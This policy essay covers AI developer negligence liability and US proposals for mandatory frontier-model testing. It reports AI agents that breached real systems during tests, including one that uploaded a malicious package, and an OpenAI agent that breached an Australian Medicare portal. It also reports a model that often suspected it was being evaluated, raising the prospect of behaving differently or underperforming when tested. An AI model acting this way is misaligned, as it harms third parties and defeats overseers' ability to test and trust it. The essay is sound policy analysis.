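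*Acting with AI* (2026) argues for a different test. Because most judges and juries lack the expertise to decide whether an AI system's output was reasonable, the paper proposes that they check whether an AI agent had specific features that let people take part in its planning. Those features would be easier to verify, but the test would not help much with the hospital attack, where the criminals were happy with what the model did.

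A guide labelled "voluntary" can still be used as evidence, as *Elledge* shows, but the label helps the developer argue that reasonable companies could choose another method. Vague advice is weak evidence of a breach. If a guide recommends testing "at appropriate times", as J-AISI's does, the plaintiff still has to prove which times were appropriate.

Frequent revisions create a timing problem, because the jury has to judge the developer by what it should have known when it acted. J-AISI's advice on AI agents, published in July 2026, could not show that a company was careless in releasing an agent in March 2026. An early draft can still be useful: the draft of NIST AI 800-2 is good evidence that some testing pitfalls were public knowledge from January 2026.

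The guide also has to apply to the product and the harm in the case. A benchmark for a general-purpose model may reveal little about a medical chatbot that another company built on it. The chatbot's maker could reasonably argue that the guide was meant for other developers.

### Proving that the test would have helped

Causation may be the hardest element for plaintiffs in AI cases, according to Och. In the hospital example, the patients would have to prove that the attack would probably not have happened if the developer had run the test. They would need to show that the test would have revealed the danger, that the developer would have acted on the result, and that its action would have stopped the criminals.

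With these made-up numbers, a developer could be careless and still win. After the guidance came out, the test was worth its cost, so skipping it was negligent under the Hand formula. But testing would have prevented only 40% of such attacks, so without other evidence, the patients could not show that it would more likely than not have prevented this one.

The plaintiffs would need evidence about the particular model. An expert could run the recommended test on the version the criminals used, if the developer had kept a copy. If the test showed that the model could easily break into hospital systems, that would be strong evidence that a test before release would have found the same thing. Internal emails might show whether the company would then have delayed the release. The developer could argue that the criminals would otherwise have used an open-weight model with similar abilities.

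Good records matter as evidence, and many guides recommend keeping them. *Acting with AI* proposes that if a developer's logs are missing or selective, a court should be able to assume that the missing records would have hurt the developer's case, or make the developer disprove the allegation. Otherwise, a company that tested badly and recorded nothing could benefit from the plaintiff's lack of evidence.

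The developer could also argue that the criminals' own actions broke the chain of causation, particularly if they had "jailbroken" the model (tricked it into ignoring its safeguards). *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow this defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks, so that companies could not rely on it after releasing a model with weak protection. If a guide had described a simple jailbreak and how to test for it, the developer would struggle to argue that the jailbreak was unforeseeable.

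### Lawsuits against AI developers

No court appears to have ruled on whether an AI developer was negligent because it departed from guidance by NIST or a safety institute. Fryc writes that courts are already using NIST's AI framework to define the standard of care, but the decisions cited for this are mostly about older products and settings, such as playgrounds and cruise ships. Fryc cites the only AI case among them, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, as an example of plaintiffs using product liability.

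In *Garcia*, a mother whose 14-year-old son died by suicide alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had encouraged him and that the company had failed to use reasonable care with young customers. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) treats the ruling as a turning point for liability over AI design. But the judge only had to decide whether the claims could proceed, not how a careful company would have tested its chatbot. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

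Several later suits against OpenAI also include negligence claims. In the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide claim that the company designed ChatGPT carelessly and failed to warn users. They have also accused OpenAI of squeezing months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes another suit over a user's suicide, in which the plaintiffs say OpenAI gathered extensive information about his suicidal thoughts but still gave him guidance that increased the risk.

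A testing guide could support a claim like the Raine family's allegation about testing, but OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, before NIST finished its Generative AI Profile (July 2024) and before the EU code suggested 20 business days for testing (July 2025). Neither document could show what OpenAI should have done before the release, though the profile might be relevant to whether OpenAI should have kept the model available unchanged.

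Three Tech Justice Law Project complaints from the summer of 2026 show the range of claims. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) combines negligence with wrongful death. *Winters Complaint* (2026) concerns a man who asked ChatGPT about his symptoms hours before a medical emergency. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a negligence claim based on California's business code and a claim for "negligent undertaking". Under that doctrine, a company that takes on a task to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly if this makes the danger worse or if people relied on it. A plaintiff could try to use this doctrine against a developer that promised to test its models and then tested them badly.

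In June, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's consumer protection law and common law. Rinkerman (2026) calls this the first such lawsuit by a state.

Much of this litigation is about vulnerable users and harmful advice, while CAISI concentrates on cyber-attacks and weapons. NIST's Generative AI Profile is more relevant because it lists users' "emotional entanglement" with AI systems as a risk. Plaintiffs may well cite the profile as background, but the central allegations in these cases concern the product's design, its warnings and what the company knew.

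Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) suggests that rulings in such cases could set safety standards in practice before Congress acts. Some of the cases would have to reach a judgment, because when the parties settle, as they did in *Garcia*, nobody rules on which tests the developer should have run.

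## Whether testing of frontier models should be mandatory

Negligence law can make a developer pay damages for skipping a test only after someone has been hurt. In 2026 a growing number of American politicians, campaign groups and AI executives argued that Congress should require testing in advance. The Trump administration and the Republican Speaker of the House preferred to rely on the companies. On 29 September, after President Trump met AI executives at the White House, reporters asked him why the companies should regulate themselves, and he replied, "Because they're outstanding people," according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

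"Mandatory testing" can refer to several duties. A law could require a developer to let the government test a model, to run its own tests, to meet a safety standard, or to wait for permission before releasing the model. Some people who support mandatory government testing oppose requiring permission for release.

### Proposals for a federal law

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, has made two of the main proposals. His July 2026 bill, the Secure AI Development Act, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a frontier model's weights, and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, points out that the NSA could not stop the release and that developers would decide whether to fix any flaws it found. The bill also does not specify what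 happens if 21 days is too short to finish the tests.

This bill would give NIST's work a legal effect it lacks today. A board based at NIST would write and periodically review the tests that determine which models are capable enough to be covered. A model's result on one of these tests could therefore put its developer under a legal duty.

In September Warner offered a different bill, which would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. In July he had proposed only a voluntary system for reporting incidents, according to a summary by the Office of Sen. Warner (2026).

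Warner asked the Senate on 29 September to pass the new bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected, so the Senate never voted on the bill itself. Belmore (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, that Warner had not given up.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Under it, the Department of Energy would test models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in California's SB 53. Nobody could release such a model without taking part in the programme and supplying any code, data or weights the department requested. But a developer that took part could release its model even if the results were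 bad. A year later, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law:

- companies would assess a model's risks each time they began training it or using it internally
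- government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test it
- outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee
- a much more capable model could not help to develop its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days
- the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable

He left many details open, though his company had filled in some of them in June in its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026). The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Fines would rise with a company's global revenue and with repeated violations.

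| Proposal | Trigger | Access before release | Tester | Power to block | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner, July 2026 | Strong performance on tasks that pose serious risks to security, the economy or public safety | 21 days | NSA | None | At least $100,000 a day |
| Warner, September 2026 | A frontier developer's new model | 45 days | AI Safety Board | Roll Call reports none | Roll Call reports none |
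| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | More than 10²⁶ training operations | No fixed period | Department of Energy | Only if the developer does not take part | At least $1 million a day |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Training, internal use or release of a frontier model | No fixed period | Agencies or licensed organisations | Yes | Fines based on revenue, in Anthropic's June framework |

The minimum daily fine under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill is ten times the one in Warner's July bill. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue that refused access for a year would owe at least $36.5 million under Warner's bill, or about 0.2% of its revenue, and at least $365 million under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, or about 1.8%. A company might treat the smaller sum as a cost of doing business, although the actual fine could be higher under either bill.

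Other senators were negotiating a broader bill. Their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. But on 11 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the negotiators disagreed about how far to go. By the end of the month the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he was still working on a bill about catastrophic risks with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar.

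Neither chamber appears to have passed a bill on compulsory testing by early December, and any bill still pending on 3 January will lapse.

### The case for keeping testing voluntary

One argument against mandatory testing is that a fixed testing period could delay releases unnecessarily. When testing is voluntary, a developer and an institute can agree on two days for a small update and a month for a new model. Warner's September bill would make a developer wait 45 days after handing over a model before releasing it. If the developer then changed the model to fix a flaw, the board might have to decide whether the result was a new model that needed another 45 days.

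The delay could be shorter in practice, because a company can prepare its launch while evaluators test a nearly finished version. Congress could also exempt small updates. The delay is still a real problem, but solving it mostly means deciding how long the period should be and what should start it.

Supporters of voluntary testing also worry that companies may share less with a body that can punish them. Warner's July bill partly addresses this because it fines developers for refusing access but sets no penalty for a bad test result, so they have less reason to hide one. A company could still hand over its model and do nothing to help the NSA understand it.

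A stronger objection is that test methods are immature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's plan for federal regulation for giving far more detail on overriding state laws than on measurement methods, thresholds and assessors. It says most of what the system would need "has yet to be built". Anthropic also concedes that there is not yet a mature group of independent evaluators.

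If Congress required developers to follow the January 2026 draft of NIST AI 800-2, developers might have to keep using its methods after researchers had found better ones. Congress could avoid this, as Warner's bill does, by naming the body that sets the tests and leaving the tests out of the statute. But that gives officials more discretion, and Cruz's main complaint about the bill was that it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority.

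Cruz said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". Anthropic's framework includes an option that might satisfy him. The agency would have to sue a developer and persuade a court before restricting a model. It could sue only over listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and could not rely on its own view of the danger. In an emergency, the government could restrict a model before going to court, but the restriction would end after a set time unless a court upheld it.

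Opponents of regulation also point to competition with China. Cruz described AI development as an economic and ideological race, and delaying only American companies could help their Chinese competitors. A law would also do little about Chinese open-weight models, because their developers could publish the weights abroad without giving an American agency early access.

The argument about competition with China is weaker against a few weeks of testing than against an open-ended power to block releases. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. The forecaster Eli Lifland wants a much longer slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he accepts that the American lead is too short for that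 and therefore puts more weight on an international agreement.

Another worry is regulatory capture, in which large companies help write rules they can afford and smaller rivals cannot. If a testing programme cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion, but 20% for one earning $100 million.

Thresholds can reduce this problem. Under Anthropic's framework, a start-up with $100 million in revenue and $400 million in research spending would be exempt, however capable its model. That protects competition but leaves a potentially dangerous model untested. Amodei also wants companies that comply with the law to remain fully liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that only wanted protection for itself would be more likely to ask for a safe harbour.

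Large companies can shape voluntary rules too, and often more easily, because they choose their own standards and evaluators. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) supports regulation but warns against leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. The risk of capture is a good reason for Congress to consult people outside those companies before it writes a law, but it doesn't justify leaving the same companies in charge without one.

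In *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, Bolt (2026) reports an argument by Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, that AI companies can slow down without the government's permission if they think they are moving too fast. Anthropic has slowed down slightly by delaying the main training run for its next model by six weeks. But it continued its other research, and the AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

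### The case for a legal duty

Amodei's answer to Sacks is about competitors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Suppose two companies finish similar models on 1 June. One gives evaluators 45 days to test its model, while the other releases its model immediately and spends six weeks signing up the first company's potential customers. The first company may not be willing to wait again. A law that applied to both would remove the advantage of skipping the tests.

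The pressure is greater when companies need investors. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator who co-sponsored Warner's September bill, doubted that companies heading for record share sales would regulate themselves rather than maximise their value.

Companies have some incentive to be careful even without a law. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's good practices to attract staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This is his own account of his company's influence, and his call for legislation suggests he does not think such influence is enough.

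OpenAI's leaders have also asked for common limits. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November requiring companies to prove their safeguards before their models cross the next capability threshold.

Supporters of a legal duty add that a company can leave a voluntary arrangement, choose which models or versions to submit, and release a model regardless of what the evaluators find. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), organisations including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen argued that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for government standards and compulsory independent audits.

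CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, which defenders of the voluntary system can cite as evidence that companies cooperate. But submitting one model does not oblige a company to submit the next, and the case for a legal duty is strongest for models that developers do not want tested.

Having access to a model does not give evaluators the power to stop its release. If they found that it could help an amateur build a biological weapon, they could warn the developer and ministers, but someone else would need legal authority to intervene. In June Amodei and Anthropic proposed compulsory testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of airliner designs before the aircraft carry passengers. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei wanted the tests to cover cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control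 and automated research.

Aviation regulators have decades of experience with what makes an aircraft unsafe, but nobody has an equivalent standard for passing a frontier model. Lifland thinks that, with the current science, contested judgements about blocking models are unavoidable. He still supports the power to block them because he thinks companies are even less likely to weigh the risks in the public interest.

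The US government can already interrupt access to some models under other laws, as the June shutdown of Anthropic's models showed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that the Commerce Department, citing undefined national security concerns, had ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals. Supporters of voluntary testing could argue that the government therefore does not need another emergency power.

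But the episode also shows that developers are at risk without a clear statute. Amodei wants blocking decisions to follow "a well-defined administrative process", so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily and in secret. A law with published grounds for blocking and a right of appeal could restrict the government as well as developers.

### How the events of 2026 bear on the argument

Several models broke into real computer systems during tests in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the environment was real and pursued their tasks recklessly. OpenAI's agents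 hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and Meta and Google confirmed that their own models had entered companies' systems during tests.

These incidents support a legal duty to contain models and report accidents. In June an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). A 30-day rule like Warner's could have revealed the breach sooner. However, his bill would have required a report to an American board, and Australia would have depended on that board to pass it on.

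The incidents are weaker evidence for a compulsory access period before release, because the harm happened during testing, in some cases before anyone had decided to release the model. Warner's 45-day rule would not have stopped a developer from connecting a test environment to the internet by mistake. Amodei's proposal fits these cases better, because his risk assessments would begin with training and internal use. A law that required more cyber tests without rules for isolating the models might lead to more break-ins.

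When reporting is voluntary, companies choose what to disclose. Supporters of voluntary testing can point out that Anthropic published its own account, including its judgement that the models had behaved badly. But the letter to Senate leaders said that AI companies had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models, and California makes a similar allegation against OpenAI in its lawsuit.

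A review by METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face incident, has lessons for both sides. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. METR had much less confidence in the company's safeguards and alignment training, and it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

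The review shows that voluntary access can produce frank public criticism. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared, which shows why outsiders need more than a company's public documents. Another developer could refuse to share such examples, which favours giving independent evaluators a legal right to information.

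METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk, which is a problem for anyone who wants test results to decide whether a model may be released. An agency with the same evidence might approve a dangerous model, or block a safe one and struggle to justify the decision in court.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), UK AISI reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. This makes the problem worse, because if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a good result may be poor evidence of what it will do for customers.

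The model may not have changed its behaviour in all the cases counted in the 96% figure. The figure is also less relevant to tests of what a model can do, although a model could underperform on those too in order to appear harmless. The result still supports the objection that a law might entrench unreliable tests and give the public false confidence.

However, the institute discovered the problem because it had early access to the model. Evaluators who could study the model's reasoning, inspect its training and watch how staff used it would rely less on how it behaved in a staged test. The 2026 evidence therefore supports compulsory access and incident reporting more strongly than an automatic ban based on a test score.

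### Designs between voluntary and mandatory testing

Warner's July bill would require developers to provide their models for government testing, but it would not prescribe how they run their own tests or require them to act on the NSA's findings. Government evaluators could follow NIST AI 800-2, or switch to a better method when one appeared, without Congress amending the law. The guide would not bind developers, though it could affect what the government learned about their models.

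Such a system would answer the complaint that companies can refuse to take part. It would work less well if a developer ignored serious findings, because the bill would allow the government only to offer guidance. Congress could also require developers to reply in writing to each serious finding before release, though the final decision would still be theirs.

The draft Great American AI Act would have private auditors do more of the evaluation and put CAISI in charge of licensing them. A developer would owe $1 million for each violation, such as failing to report a hazard its auditor found, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Some in the industry object to the "aggressive auditing regime" and the amount of information they would have to share.

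This design could indirectly give CAISI's guides force. If following NIST AI 800-2 became a condition of the licence, an auditor that ignored the guide could lose its business. The guide would bind the auditor, and the developer would have to cooperate with an audit that followed it. CAISI could then tighten the methods by revising its licence conditions, if Congress had given it that power.

Private evaluators can depend financially on the companies they judge. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which developers seek out the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign the highest-rated ones to companies at random. Evaluators could also be paid from a common industry fund. Under Anthropic's framework, evaluators would publish a review of the developer's risk report and state where they disagreed with it. The developer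 could suppress the review only to protect confidential information.

Some AI companies prefer an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with them, according to King & Spalding. FINRA can fine and expel brokers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. An AI version could hire experts and update its tests faster than most agencies. But if companies controlled it without similar supervision, they would again be setting their own rules, which is what the groups that wrote to the Senate want to prevent.

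A comply-or-explain duty would interfere less. Britain's corporate governance code already places such a duty on listed companies, which may depart from a provision if they explain why. For AI testing, a law could require each large developer to state whether it had followed each practice in the current version of NIST AI 800-2 and to give reasons for any departure. A developer could lawfully choose another method, but it would break the law by giving a false answer or none.

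This would suit a guide that NIST is still revising. If a recommended benchmark had leaked into a model's training data, for example, the developer could use a different one and explain why, and other evaluators could learn from the explanation. SB 53 does not require such explanations.

Companies can also meet a duty to explain with stock phrases, which is a long-standing complaint about the British code. "We used an internal method better suited to our model" would technically be an explanation, but nobody outside the company could judge it. The duty would work better if CAISI could ask for the method and results and publish its own assessment of the company's answer. Without access to the model, though, CAISI still couldn't verify much of that answer.
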